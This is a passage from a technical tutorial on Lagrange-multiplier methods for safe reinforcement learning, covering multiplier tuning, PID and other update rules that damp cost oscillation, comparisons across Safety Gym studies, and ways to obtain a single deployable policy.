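With several limits, each multiplier needs its own cost estimate and value network. Each λᵢ rises when its cost is above its limit and falls when it is below, and the combined advantage subtracts the sum of λᵢAᵢ from the reward advantage. Many benchmarks avoid this by adding the costs together. A single limit of 25 on the total would treat 25 broken vases and 25 collisions with people as equally acceptable, and a single multiplier could not discourage one more than the other. OmniSafe's documentation lists difficulty handling several costs directly as a weakness of Lagrangian methods, and its standard multiplier class holds one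 multiplier and one limit.

### The starting price and the two learning rates

Published settings differ widely:

| Experiment or example | Starting λ | Rate for λ | Rate for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tessler and colleagues, robots | 0 | 0.0000005 | 0.0003 |
| Tessler and colleagues, grid world | 0.6 | 0.000025 | 0.001 |
| SafePO | 0.001 | 0.035 | 0.0003 |
| Spoor and colleagues | 1 | 0.035 | 0.0003 |

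In the robot experiments of 2018, the learning rate for λ was 600 times smaller than the policy's. In the two recent setups, it is over 100 times larger than the policy's. The raw ratio exaggerates the change, because the costs are in different units and the policy takes many steps for each step of λ. Spoor and colleagues, for example, run 20 update iterations on the policy network per batch and update λ once.

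A low starting price lets the agent learn the task before the limit takes effect, but it allows violations early on. Tessler and colleagues warn that a high starting price can make the penalty outweigh the reward entirely, because the agent earns little early in training. The agent may then settle on a policy that avoids cost by doing nothing useful. In the grid world, they started the price at 0.6 to shorten the initial phase of training. Spoor and colleagues started at 1, which is moderate only because they used the gradient rescaling described above.

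### Why early proofs keep the price slow

The slope formula for the dual function assumes that the policy is the best one at the current price. In the loop, λ changes while the policy is still learning, so Ĉ is the cost of a partly trained policy. Early convergence proofs handle this by making λ change much more slowly than the policy, which is called using two timescales.

Let ηₖ be the step size for λ at update k and αₖ the step size for the policy. Tessler and colleagues require that

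Σ ηₖ = Σ αₖ = ∞, Σ (ηₖ² + αₖ²) < ∞, and ηₖ/αₖ → 0.

The infinite sums let the policy and λ move as far as they need to. The finite sum of squares makes the effect of random noise die out. The last condition separates the timescales by making λ's step size shrink faster than the policy's. For example, ηₖ = 1/k and αₖ = 1/k⁰·⁶ satisfy all three conditions, and after 100,000 updates λ's step size is a hundredth of the policy's.

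The price λ is then almost constant while the policy learns, so training the policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and the policy approaches a solution to it. The policy adapts before λ has moved noticeably, so each change in λ is close to a step down the dual function. The best policy changes with λ, but by the envelope theorem, a result from economics, the slope of the dual function need not include this effect. The policy already maximises the Lagrangian, so a small change in policy has no first-order effect on the maximum.

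The argument also requires that learning at a fixed price finds the best policy. Training a neural network may reach only a local optimum, so Tessler and colleagues prove convergence only to a local solution.

A slow price has a cost that simple arithmetic gives exactly. As long as λ stays above zero, the plain rule adds η times the excess at every update. To climb from λ₀ to λ*, the excesses must therefore add up to

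(λ* − λ₀)/η.

Halving the price's learning rate, η, doubles the total violation before the price reaches the right value. In the two-action problem, suppose the price λ starts at 0, η is 0.01, and the policy adapts fully before each price update. Until λ passes 1, the agent always plays A and exceeds the limit by 0.6 per step, so each update raises λ by 0.006. The agent therefore spends 167 updates at 2.5 times the limit. Starting λ at 0.9 would reduce this to 17 updates.

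Adam gives a different result because its steps hardly depend on the size of a steady excess. With SafePO's settings and a cost that stayed at 50, λ would need about 29 updates to reach 1. At 20 episodes per update, that is 580 episodes at twice the limit. These violations are harmless in a simulator, but a robot learning on a factory floor would cause real damage. Stooke and colleagues criticise slow multipliers for this reason.

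Working code rarely meets the conditions of the proofs. OmniSafe's multiplier class keeps the learning rate for λ constant. Tessler and colleagues multiplied their learning rate for λ by 1 − 10⁻⁹ at each decay, so even a million decays would reduce it by only 0.1%. Their theorem therefore supports the algorithm's general design but does not cover the runs they report.

### From Borkar to Safety Gym

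The two-timescale method for CMDPs goes back to *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes* (Borkar, 2005). An actor-critic algorithm trains a policy, the actor, using a value estimate, the critic. Borkar's version handled limits on long-run average cost and stored a separate entry for every state, which is feasible only in small problems. *An actor–critic algorithm with function approximation* (Bhatnagar, 2010) replaced the entries with adjustable functions and covered discounted problems with several limits.

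Tessler and colleagues applied the approach to deep neural networks and called it reward constrained policy optimization. The critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly and the price slowest. They tested it on six simulated robots with a limit of 25% on average torque. The final torque ranged from 15.2% to 26.7%, and three of the six robots ended slightly over the limit. On a running robot called HalfCheetah, a fixed price of 0.00001 gave a reward of 2,462 but a torque of 40.8%, and a fixed price of 0.1 reduced the reward to about zero. The adaptive price gave a reward of 1,547 and a torque of 26.7%.

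Their paper also states that the solution of the priced problem approaches the constrained solution as λ increases, and OmniSafe's documentation repeats this. The two-action problem is a counterexample. At every price above 1, the agent always plays B and earns nothing, while the constrained optimum is 0.4. A method that only raised λ could leave the agent overly cautious. The actual update rule avoids this because it also lowers λ whenever the cost is below the limit.

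PPO with a multiplier, called PPO-Lagrangian, became a standard baseline with OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of tasks in which simulated robots must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on 18 of the tasks, with one cost for all hazards and a limit of 25 per episode. On average, PPO-Lagrangian's violation of the limit was only 2.6% of unconstrained PPO's, but it kept only 24% of PPO's reward. With a four-legged robot called Doggo, its reward was zero, although plain PPO learned to walk. Ray and colleagues ran each experiment three times and tuned the settings by hand, so better tuning might have preserved more of the reward.

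Spoor and colleagues' more recent runs ended closer to the limit. With a limit of 25, the average final cost over ten runs ranged from 19.9 to 27.8 across the eight tasks and was slightly above the limit on four. Individual runs varied much more. On HalfCheetah, the average was 22.3 with a standard deviation of 15.1. Spoor and colleagues therefore raise the possibility of training with a stricter limit than the one the final policy must meet.

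### Diagnosing a failed run

If no policy can meet the limit, λ keeps rising. Suppose B in the two-action problem cost 0.5 instead of 0. Every policy would then exceed the limit by at least 0.1, and the plain rule would add at least 0.1η to λ at every update. The weight on reward, 1/(1 + λ), would shrink towards zero, and the agent would end up minimising cost alone.

An upper bound on λ stops this growth, and OmniSafe offers an optional one. But if the bound is below the optimal λ, the agent may never meet a limit that it could have met. An engineer who knows a policy that meets the limit with a margin can use the Slater condition to calculate a safe bound. If λ still stays at this bound, the problem is in the training, because the known policy already meets the limit.

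A λ of zero is correct when the limit is not binding, meaning that the best policy without the limit would already meet it. Early in training, a λ of zero is weak evidence of this, because an agent that has not yet learned to move may also have a low cost.

A collapse in reward is harder to interpret, because either training or the limit itself can cause it. In one of Tessler and colleagues' tests, a two-legged robot called Walker2d earned a reward of 3,364 without any penalty and used 24.6% torque, within the limit of 25%. With the adaptive price, it earned only 592 and used 25.2%. The limit was achievable at full reward, so the loss came from training. In other cases, the limit itself lowers the reward. On a navigation task, Spoor and colleagues' PPO-Lagrangian agents earned 22.8 with a limit of 25 and 6.6 with a limit of 10. Agents trained at the best fixed price for the stricter limit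 earned 5.8, which suggests that the adaptive price did not cause the drop.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ keeps rising and cost stays above the limit | No policy meets the limit | Train an agent to minimise cost alone and compare its cost with d | Raise the limit or change the task |
| λ keeps rising, although some policy is known to meet the limit | Costs arrive too late for the discount factor, or the policy learns too slowly | Measure the delay between actions and their costs | Raise the discount factor for cost or the policy's learning rate |
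| λ stays at zero and cost is below the limit | The limit is not binding | Train without the limit and measure the cost | None needed |
| λ stays at zero and cost is above the limit | The update uses discounted cost or receives no cost signal | Add up the cost of a few episodes by hand | Correct the cost that enters the update |
| Reward collapses early, with cost far below the limit | The price was too high too early | Restart with a lower initial λ or a lower rate for λ | Keep the lower setting if reward recovers |
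| Reward is low, with cost close to the limit | The limit is expensive, or training has stopped at a poor policy | Train at several fixed prices and compare rewards at similar cost | Relax the limit in the first case and retrain in the second |

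## Damping oscillation and overshoot

In some training runs, the constrained quantity never stops swinging above and below its limit, and the Lagrange multiplier lags about a quarter of a cycle behind. Stooke and colleagues saw these swings, or an overshoot that was slow to die out, in most Safety Gym tasks when they used the plain update rule. The agent exceeds the limit during every upward swing, and if training stops during one, the final policy exceeds it too.

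### Why cost and price chase each other

While the multiplier stays above zero, the plain rule sets it to its starting value plus η times the sum of all past excesses. Control engineers call this integral control. The sum grows as long as the constrained quantity is above its limit, so the multiplier peaks only when that quantity has fallen back to the limit. By then the multiplier is too high and pushes the quantity below the limit.

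The two-action problem shows the whole cycle. Suppose each update changes p, the probability of playing A, by a small gradient step instead of jumping to the best policy for the current multiplier λ. The Lagrangian has slope 1 − λ in p. With a learning rate of 0.1 for both variables, each update adds 0.1(p − 0.4) to λ and then 0.1(1 − λ) to p. Let p start at the limit of 0.4, and λ at 0.9, slightly below its correct value of 1.

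While λ is below 1, p rises, peaking at 0.5 after 16 updates, when λ reaches 1. The cost is still above the limit, so λ keeps rising and reaches 1.1 after 31 updates, when p is back at 0.4. The high λ then drives p down to 0.3, and the cycle repeats about every 63 updates. The average cost over a cycle is 0.4, but half of the policies in the cycle break the limit.

In this problem, the swings stay the same size because the multiplier is updated first and the policy update then uses its new value. If both updates used the old values, the swings would grow by about 0.5% per update. Quadrupling the multiplier's learning rate would make the swings half as large and half as long.

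### The oscillator equation

Platt and Barr analysed this behaviour for constrained optimisation in general in 1988, and Stooke and colleagues extend their derivation. Let x be the weights of the policy, f(x) the expected reward with its sign reversed, and g(x) = C − d the excess cost. If training takes very small steps and the price stays above zero, then

ẋ = −∇f − λ∇g and λ̇ = κg.

A dot marks a rate of change, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and κ is the price's learning rate relative to the policy's. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

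ẍ + Aẋ + κg∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

This is the equation of a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the policy back towards the limit, and the pull grows with the excess. The matrix A, which contains the curvature of the reward and the cost, acts as friction. Platt and Barr proved that training converges to a solution at the limit if A is positive definite, meaning there is friction in every direction. A is not guaranteed to be positive definite for a neural network. In the two-action problem, reward and cost are both straight lines in p, so A is zero and the equation becomes p̈ + κ(p − 0.4) = 0, which makes p oscillate around 0.4 without ever settling.

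The equation also implies that the swings disappear once κ is below a²/4, for a single weight with friction a and a constraint function of slope 1. Updating the multiplier slowly therefore prevents oscillation if there is already friction, but the agent violates the constraint for longer before the multiplier reaches the right value.

Stooke and colleagues' remedy is to add β times the current excess to the price. In control engineering this is a proportional term. The price then changes at the rate κg + βġ, and the equation becomes

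ẍ + (A + β∇g∇gᵀ)ẋ + κg∇g = 0.

The matrix ∇g∇gᵀ is positive semidefinite, so the new term can only add damping, and it does so along the direction in which the cost changes. The term doesn't move the equilibrium, because both the excess and its rate of change are zero there. In the two-action problem with β = 2, the cost peaks at 0.44 after nine updates and then returns to 0.4 without falling below it.

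A derivative term adds γ times the cost's rate of change to the multiplier, which then starts to rise before the cost reaches the limit. But this term adds inertia rather than friction. In the two-action problem, the equation becomes (1 + γ)p̈ + κ(p − 0.4) = 0, so γ = 3 halves the size of the swings and doubles their period, but they never die out. In larger problems, the term also responds to the curvature of the cost, and Stooke and colleagues warn that it may cause instability.

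### The PID multiplier

The combined rule is a PID controller, short for proportional, integral and derivative. The engineer picks three gains, K_P, K_I and K_D, none of them negative. The running sum I and the previous cost start at zero. After each batch, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. Measure the average episode cost Ĉ and compute the excess Δ = Ĉ − d.
2. Compute the increase since the previous measurement, ∂ = max(0, Ĉ − C_prev).
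3. Update the running sum, I = max(0, I + Δ).
4. Set the price, λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).
5. Store Ĉ as C_prev, and update the policy at the new price.

With K_P and K_D set to zero, this is the plain rule. The integral term is necessary because, when the cost stays at the limit, the other two terms are zero and only the integral term can keep the multiplier above zero. The maximum in step 2 makes the derivative term resist increases in cost without slowing decreases.

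For example, with a limit of 25, K_I = 0.01 and successive costs of 50, 30 and 20, the plain rule sets the multiplier to 0.25, 0.30 and 0.25, so the multiplier rises even as the cost falls from 50 to 30. Adding K_P = 0.1 changes these values to 2.75, 0.8 and 0. If the cost later climbs from 10 to 20, a K_D of 0.1 adds 1 to the multiplier although the agent is still within the limit.

Cost estimates from a batch are noisy, and taking a derivative amplifies the noise. Stooke and colleagues therefore smoothed both new terms with moving averages and computed the increase over 15 iterations instead of one.

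"Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods" (2020) tested the rule on four Safety Gym tasks, with limits from 25 to 200 and four runs per setting. It varied the integral gain K_I over several orders of magnitude and tried the proportional gain K_P at 0, 0.25 and 1. The main measure was total violation over training. On all four tasks, the proportional term reduced this total for every K_I below 0.1. On a task with the four-legged Doggo robot, it also gave combinations of high reward and low violation that the plain rule (K_P = 0) did not reach at any K_I. These were the best results on the benchmark at the time.

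The plain rule could also suppress the swings if it changed the multiplier λ fast enough, but the agent then earned less reward. With K_I = 0.1 on another Doggo task, noise in the cost estimates made the weight on cost, λ/(1 + λ), jump from one extreme to the other. When this weight is near 1, the reward has almost no effect on the policy update. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the weight stayed fairly steady, so the agent could learn from the reward at every iteration.

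Stooke and colleagues' gradient rescaling is even more useful with a PID rule, because without it the engineer would have to retune three gains whenever the units of reward change. They also tried scaling by how far each objective would move the policy's action probabilities, but this worked less consistently.

### A larger test with no overall winner

Spoor and colleagues compared the plain rule, which they call gradient ascent, with a PID rule and with the best fixed multiplier. They used the eight tasks from their sweep of fixed multipliers, with two limits per task and ten runs per combination, for a total of 2,480 runs. The table gives average reward, with average cost in brackets, for some combinations.

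| Task | Limit | Best fixed price | Gradient ascent | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 10 | 5.8 (8.5) | 6.6 (9.1) | 22.3 (27.5) |
| PointGoal | 25 | 23.8 (25.5) | 22.8 (25.5) | 24.7 (30.8) |
| PointButton | 10 | 0.3 (11.4) | 0.5 (7.8) | 3.8 (15.6) |
| PointButton | 25 | 3.8 (14.1) | 5.6 (26.7) | 5.4 (24.9) |
| Hopper | 25 | 1,292 (6.3) | 1,683 (24.5) | 1,444 (26.6) |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | 4,089 (284) | 2,940 (315) | 3,366 (387) |

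Among the methods whose average cost met the limit, gradient ascent earned the most reward in seven of the 16 combinations, PID in six and the fixed price in two. In the remaining combination, PointGoal with a limit of 25, no method met the limit. Costs also varied widely around the averages. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 25, for example, PID had an average cost of 16.8 with a standard deviation of 28.3.

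This is weak evidence against PID control, because Spoor and colleagues tried only one PID setting, with K_P and K_I at 0.0001 and no derivative term, which they list as a limitation. On PointGoal with a limit of 10, PID exceeded the limit by 17.5. At that excess, the proportional term adds only 0.00175 to the Lagrange multiplier, and the integral term raises it by the same amount per update. The multiplier started at 1, and the best fixed value for this limit was 4.67. At that rate, reaching 4.67 would take about 2,100 updates, but each run had only 1,750, so the multiplier may still have been rising when training ended.

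### The return-cost frontier

The runs with fixed multipliers also show how much each limit reduces reward. Spoor and colleagues plotted the average reward at each multiplier against the average cost. The resulting curve, the return-cost frontier, estimates the highest reward available at each level of cost. Its slope is the extra reward from allowing one more unit of cost, which is the shadow price in the task's units.

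On PointGoal, moving from the best fixed multiplier for a limit of 10 to the best one for a limit of 25 adds 17 units of cost and 18 units of reward, or about 1.1 units of reward per unit of cost. PID's result at the higher limit adds another 5.4 units of cost but only 0.9 units of reward. PID's high reward under the limit of 10 therefore comes from ending further along the frontier, at a cost above the limit, rather than from better learning.

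A designer with some freedom over the limit can look for the point where the frontier bends. On PointCircle, the frontier is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat beyond it, so tightening the limit from 150 to 20 loses little reward, while going below 20 loses a lot. On PointButton, the slope is roughly constant, so there is no bend to guide the choice. A straight frontier also makes the Lagrange multiplier harder to set. As in the two-action problem, every point on a straight stretch is optimal at the same multiplier, so a small error in the multiplier can change the cost a lot.

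Hopper's frontier is steep below a cost of 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. The true frontier can't have this shape, because an agent could choose at random, before each episode, between a policy with a cost of 25 and one with a cost well above 300. Its average reward would then be higher than the curve shows for its average cost. The dip must therefore come from imperfect training or from the way Spoor and colleagues smoothed the curve.

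The frontier also depends on the learning algorithm. In a preliminary test on PointCircle, soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns from stored past experience, gave a less favourable curve than PPO. Slopes from different tasks are hard to compare because multiplying the rewards by 10 makes the frontier ten times steeper.

Spoor and colleagues recommend testing any method at limits from both the steep and flat regions of the frontier, such as 15 and 40 for PointGoal or 5, 200 and 400 for Hopper. Tracing a full frontier takes 250 runs per task, or about 5,750 processor-core-hours. Testing five multiplier values with three runs each would take about 345 core-hours and may be enough to find a bend.

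### Proportional terms inside the policy update

Adding a penalty of (ρ/2) × excess² to the policy's objective also adds friction. Its gradient is ρ × excess × ∇g, so the effective multiplier becomes λ + ρ × excess. The added ρ × excess has the same form as a proportional term. Stooke and colleagues point out that, unlike a proportional term, the penalty also adds the curvature of the cost function to the friction matrix, which can cancel some of the friction where that curvature has the wrong sign.

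Augmented proximal policy optimization (APPO), from 2023, combines this penalty with a multiplier. In the standard version of the technique, the effective weight on the cost becomes positive before the cost reaches the limit. With λ = 1 and ρ = 0.2, this happens 5 units below the limit. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) tested APPO on nine tasks with a limit of 25 and measured how many rounds of training the agent took to return within the limit after breaking it. APPO recovered faster than the plain rule on eight of the nine tasks, taking 4.1 rounds instead of 7.1 on PointGoal and 4.6 instead of 14.0 on the four-legged Ant robot. Its final reward was higher on some tasks and lower on others.

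A fixed ρ can be too strong for one task and too weak for another. Belouadah and colleagues' own method, constraint-sensitive policy optimization (CSPO), sets the strength from the gradient of the cost. The smallest change in the weights that removes a fraction α of the excess, if the cost were a straight line, is

−α × excess × ∇g / ‖∇g‖².

When the cost is above the limit, CSPO adds α × excess / ‖∇g‖² to the Lagrange multiplier, where ∇g is the gradient of the cost with respect to the policy's weights. Suppose the excess is 10 and α is 0.3. If the gradient has length 5, a small change in the weights changes the cost a lot, and CSPO adds only 0.12 to the multiplier. If the gradient has length 1, it adds 3. This term is zero when the cost is within the limit, so it doesn't change the solutions of the original problem.

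CSPO recovered faster than the plain rule on all nine tasks and earned more reward on eight. On the ninth, CarGoal, the plain rule earned slightly more but exceeded the limit. APPO recovered faster than CSPO on Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah. On HalfCheetah, CSPO earned 2,008, while a PID rule earned 2,798 within the same limit. Belouadah and colleagues also tuned their own method, CSPO, more than APPO, setting α to 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for locomotion but keeping APPO's penalty at 0.2 throughout. A version of CSPO that sets α from the size of the violation stayed within the limit about as well but did not consistently earn more. CSPO needs a reliable estimate of the cost gradient, which is hard to get when costs are rare.

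In 2024, Chen and colleagues proposed also adjusting the policy's learning rate as the multiplier λ changes, because the best step size for the policy depends on λ. Belouadah and colleagues describe the method as PID feedback combined with policy learning rates that depend on λ, and object that it has more settings to tune. They did not include it in their experiments, so its gains can't be compared with those of APPO and CSPO.

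### A moving target for the cost

Active disturbance rejection control, an engineering method from the 1990s, treats everything a model leaves out as a single disturbance, estimates it continuously and cancels it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, apply it to the multiplier. Their model is that the second derivative of the cost equals an unknown disturbance minus the price. (They print a plus sign, but their update rule follows from a minus.) They also replace the fixed limit with a target r that starts at the current cost and glides down to d. With e = Ĉ − r, the price is

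λ = (k₁ + ωk₂)e + (k₂ + ω)ė + ωk₁∫e − r̈,

where k₁ and k₂ are gains and ω sets how quickly the estimate of the disturbance adapts. If r stays at d, this is a PID rule. The additions are the moving target and a procedure that estimates a safe lower bound for ω from recent costs. If the cost starts level at 65 with a limit of 25, and the target's speed setting is 0.1 per update, the target is about 41 after 20 updates and 27 after 50. The price then doesn't build up during an early period in which the agent could not have met the limit anyway.

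In PPO runs on a simulated racing car, the agent spent 81% of training above the limit with the plain rule, 72% with PID and 47% with the new method. With DDPG, there was almost no improvement, as the shares were 71%, 72% and 68%. The tables of violations do not include reward. In a separate test of final policies on a swimming robot, PPO had an average cost of 16.8 with the new method and 22.4 with PID, at almost the same reward.

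An ablation on the racing task suggests that some of the improvement comes from the choice of controller gains. Removing the moving target raised the violation rate from 33% to 65%. The rule then has the form of a PID controller, yet the PID baseline, which Zhang and colleagues tested at a single setting, had a rate of 79%. The method still needs tuning, since changing k₁ from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate from 20% to 70%.

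### Computing the price afresh from each batch

The rules so far change the price gradually or add corrections to a running sum. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compute a new price from each batch. For a fixed policy, the λ that minimises the Lagrangian jumps from zero to its upper bound as soon as the cost passes the limit. To avoid the jump, they minimise a different function of λ:

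τ log(average of exp((R − λC)/τ)) + λ(d − Ĉ) + λ²/(2β).

R and C are the reward and cost of each episode in the batch, and τ and β are settings. The squared term ensures a single minimum that moves smoothly as the data change. A simple search finds it in 15 steps. Unless the price is at zero or at its upper bound, it satisfies

λ = β(Ĉ + m − d),

where m is an average cost that gives more weight to episodes with a high priced reward, R − λC. If every episode costs the same, m equals Ĉ and the price becomes positive at half the limit. This gives the policy an early warning, but there is no running sum to correct a lasting error.

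In the two-action problem, the priced reward of every episode is zero at λ = 1, so m is the plain average and the formula, in costs per step, becomes 1 = β(2p − 0.4). With β = 2.5, training rests at the optimum, p = 0.4. With β = 5 it rests at 0.3, leaving a quarter of the budget unused, and with β = 2 it rests at 0.45, above the limit. Yu and colleagues prove that their method reaches the optimum for a particular β, but that value depends on the optimal price, which the engineer doesn't know in advance. On Ant, the final cost stayed below the limit for every β they tried that was at least 0.1.

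With a cost limit of 25, the method reduced the share of updates above the limit from 39% to 7% on Ant and from 42% to 13% on Walker2d. Its multiplier changed about ten times as much per update as the plain rule's, so a steadier multiplier can't explain the improvement. Aiming for a lower cost explains part of it. On Ant, the final cost was 19.7, compared with 22.5 for the plain rule, at almost the same reward. A variant with its early warning fixed at half the limit still exceeded the limit in 25% of updates, which suggests that the response to the current cost also matters.

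Yu and colleagues also report results on HASARD, a set of first-person visual tasks. Their method met the limit in all 18 settings, earned the most reward of the methods that did, and earned more than human players in six. But the baselines were archived runs from the benchmark's developers. In one setting, their method earned 19.5, while PPO without a limit earned 9.7. A better Lagrange multiplier can't raise the best possible reward above that of the unconstrained problem, so some of this gain must come from better exploration or implementation differences.

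### Comparing results across studies

Three of these studies trained agents on the same robots with the same limit of 25. The table shows average reward, with average cost in brackets, for the plain rule in each study and for the two newer methods.

| Robot | Plain rule, Spoor and colleagues | Plain rule, Belouadah and colleagues | Plain rule, Yu and colleagues | CSPO | Structural dual adaptation |
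|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,387 (27.8) | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,206 (22.5) | 3,232 (24.5) | 3,200 (19.7) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,746 (22.3) | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,940 (18.7) | 2,008 (15.5) | 3,027 (19.8) |
| Hopper | 1,683 (24.5) | 607 (22.6) | 962 (14.0) | 1,692 (7.1) | 1,682 (14.7) |

On Hopper, both newer methods earned far more reward than the plain rule in Belouadah and colleagues' study, but about as much as the plain rule earned in Spoor and colleagues' study. The two studies used the same software and the same learning rate for the Lagrange multiplier, but Spoor and colleagues trained for 35 million steps instead of 10 million, used larger networks, started the multiplier at 1 instead of 0.001 and rescaled the gradients. These choices affected final reward as much as a new update rule did.

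PID results vary even more. On PointGoal with a cost limit of 25, PID earned a reward of 24.7 at a cost of 30.8 in Spoor and colleagues' study, and 6.4 at a cost of 25.1 in Belouadah and colleagues'. Tuning effort also differed. Stooke and colleagues tried the same range of learning rates for the Lagrange multiplier with the plain rule as with their own. Belouadah and colleagues used a single rate for both CSPO and the plain rule in their main comparison. In a separate test, they tried the same range of rates with both and found CSPO less sensitive to the rate.

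The evidence on violations during training is stronger, because each newer study measured them for the plain rule in its own setup and found that its new method had fewer violations or recovered faster on most tasks. That advantage matters little for an agent that learns in a simulator and is tested before use, but it may matter more than the final reward for one that learns on a real machine.

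## Getting a single policy to deploy

Training with a Lagrange multiplier produces a long series of policies, and engineers usually deploy the last one. But the classical theorems about primal-dual training apply to the average over the series. If the cost swings above and below its limit during training, the average can meet the limit even when the last policy far exceeds it. Several recent methods have guarantees for the single policy that training returns.

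### What the classical guarantee covers

The natural policy gradient primal-dual method (NPG-PD) first appeared in 2020, and Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, give a fuller analysis. A natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the action probabilities, not the weights. For a policy stored as a table, each update multiplies the probability of action a in state s by

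exp(ηA(s, a)/(1 − γ))

and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here η is the step size and A is the advantage under the priced reward r − λc. The price follows the plain rule, with an upper bound.

The theorem assumes rewards and costs between 0 and 1, the Slater condition, and exact knowledge of every advantage. After T updates, the policies' average shortfall in reward is then at most

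7 / ((1 − γ)²√T).

Over T updates, the policies' average shortfall in reward and the amount by which their average cost exceeds the limit both shrink like 1/√T. The number of updates needed to reach an error of ε therefore grows like 1/ε², however many states and actions there are. The bound is too loose for deciding when to stop training. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the total reward is at most 100, and guaranteeing an average shortfall of 1 takes 4.9 billion updates.

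The theorem also allows low costs in some updates to cancel high costs in others. In the two-action problem, p, the probability of playing A, averaged exactly 0.4 under the plain rule, although half of the policies broke the limit. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object to average guarantees for this reason in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*. In their experiment, NPG-PD's last policy broke the limit.

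### Mixture policies

A mixture policy makes the average guarantee hold at deployment. The engineer saves the policy after every update, and the agent picks one of the saved policies at random before each episode. The mixture's expected reward and cost equal the averages over training, so the theorem applies to it.

Storage is one drawback. A network with a million weights takes about 4 MB, so saving the network after each of the 1,750 updates in one of Spoor and colleagues' runs would take about 7 GB. That fits on a server but may not fit on a small robot.

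A more serious problem is that any one policy drawn may exceed the limit. Suppose training solves the Lagrangian problem exactly for every multiplier. In the two-action problem, about 40% of the saved policies then always play A and the rest always play B. If a policy is drawn for each ten-step episode, the mixture uses 4 units on average, but it uses all 10 in 40% of episodes. The single policy with p = 0.4 has the same average and uses 7 or more in only one episode in eighteen. If the engineer draws one policy and installs it permanently, the machine has a 40% chance of always running at 2.5 times the limit.

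In a small problem, the engineer can turn the mixture into a single policy by averaging the occupancy measures of the saved policies. Averaging their action probabilities doesn't work, as the example with two doors showed, and neither does averaging network weights. But the conversion requires knowing how often each saved policy visits each state, which is impractical in large problems. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, observe that practitioners deploy the final policy anyway and give up the guarantee. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead keep updating the Lagrange multiplier after deployment.

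### A bonus for randomness

Several policies can maximise the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier, so maximising it may not return a policy that solves the constrained problem. Entropy regularisation breaks the tie by rewarding randomness. The entropy of a policy π in state s is −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s), summed over the actions a. It is zero when the choice is deterministic and highest when all actions are equally likely. Adding τ times the entropy to the Lagrangian's reward at every step leaves exactly one optimal policy for each multiplier.

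In the two-action problem, that policy plays A with probability

p = 1/(1 + exp((λ − 1)/τ)).

Without the bonus, p jumps from 1 to 0 as λ passes 1, but with the bonus p falls smoothly and equals 0.4 at λ = 1 + 0.405τ, which is 1.04 for τ = 0.1. Once an algorithm has found this value of λ, it can solve the Lagrangian problem once more with λ fixed there and get the right policy.

The smaller τ is, the more precisely λ must be set. At λ = 1, p is 0.5 for every τ, which is 25% over the limit. The error in λ that causes this is 0.04 when τ is 0.1, but only 0.004 when τ is 0.01.

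A large τ can reduce the reward, though not in the two-action problem, where the limit alone determines p. Suppose we add a third action with reward 0.3 and cost 0.4. The best policy would never use it, since mixing A and B earns 0.4 at the same cost. With τ = 0.1, the regularised solution uses it 16% of the time and earns 0.384. With τ = 0.01, it almost never uses it. In general, with n actions, the bonus lowers the discounted reward of the constrained solution by at most τ ln(n)/(1 − γ). For four actions, γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.01, that is 1.4 out of a possible 100.

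### Regularising the price

Many of the newer methods also add (μ/2)λ² to the dual function. With a learning rate of β, the price update becomes

λ ← max(0, (1 − βμ)λ + β(C − d)).

Each update now also shrinks the multiplier λ slightly, so the effect of old errors fades. But a positive λ now stops changing only when C − d = μλ, so the final policy exceeds its limit by μλ. In the two-action problem, μ = 0.1 gives p = 0.5 and μ = 0.01 gives about 0.41.

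For a given policy, the regularised Lagrange multiplier is (C − d)/μ when the cost C is above the limit d, and zero otherwise. Substituting this into the Lagrangian turns the limit into a penalty of (C − d)²/(2μ) on any excess. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use this form to bound the expected violation by 4ε + μλ*, where ε is the remaining optimisation error and λ* is the best multiplier without regularisation. They suggest training with a limit stricter by this amount, which can be calculated using the upper bound on λ* that the Slater condition gives. With μ = 0.01 in the two-action problem, training to a limit of 0.39 brings the cost back to about 0.4.

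### From dual descent to one policy step per price update

Lu and colleagues, in their October 2026 paper on last-iterate convergence, combine the two kinds of regularisation. With the limit written as a maximum cost, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Set λ to zero and choose K, the number of policy steps per price update.
2. Starting from the previous policy, take K natural policy gradient steps on r − λc plus the entropy bonus.
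3. Measure the new policy's cost and update λ by the rule above, keeping it below a bound from the Slater condition.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds.
5. Fix λ at its final value, start again from the initial policy, and take policy steps until the policy is close to the best response. Deploy that policy.

Step 5 solves for the deployed policy again using the final Lagrange multiplier, rather than taking the last policy from the loop. This works only because the entropy bonus makes the best response to that multiplier unique.

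If K, the number of policy-gradient steps between multiplier updates, is large enough to nearly solve the problem for each fixed multiplier, the algorithm is dual descent. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it needs about 1/ε⁴ policy-gradient evaluations to bring both the reward shortfall and the constraint violation down to order ε, or about 1/ε² with the leak in the multiplier update. Each inner loop takes only about ln(1/ε) steps, but the engineer has to decide when each problem is solved well enough.

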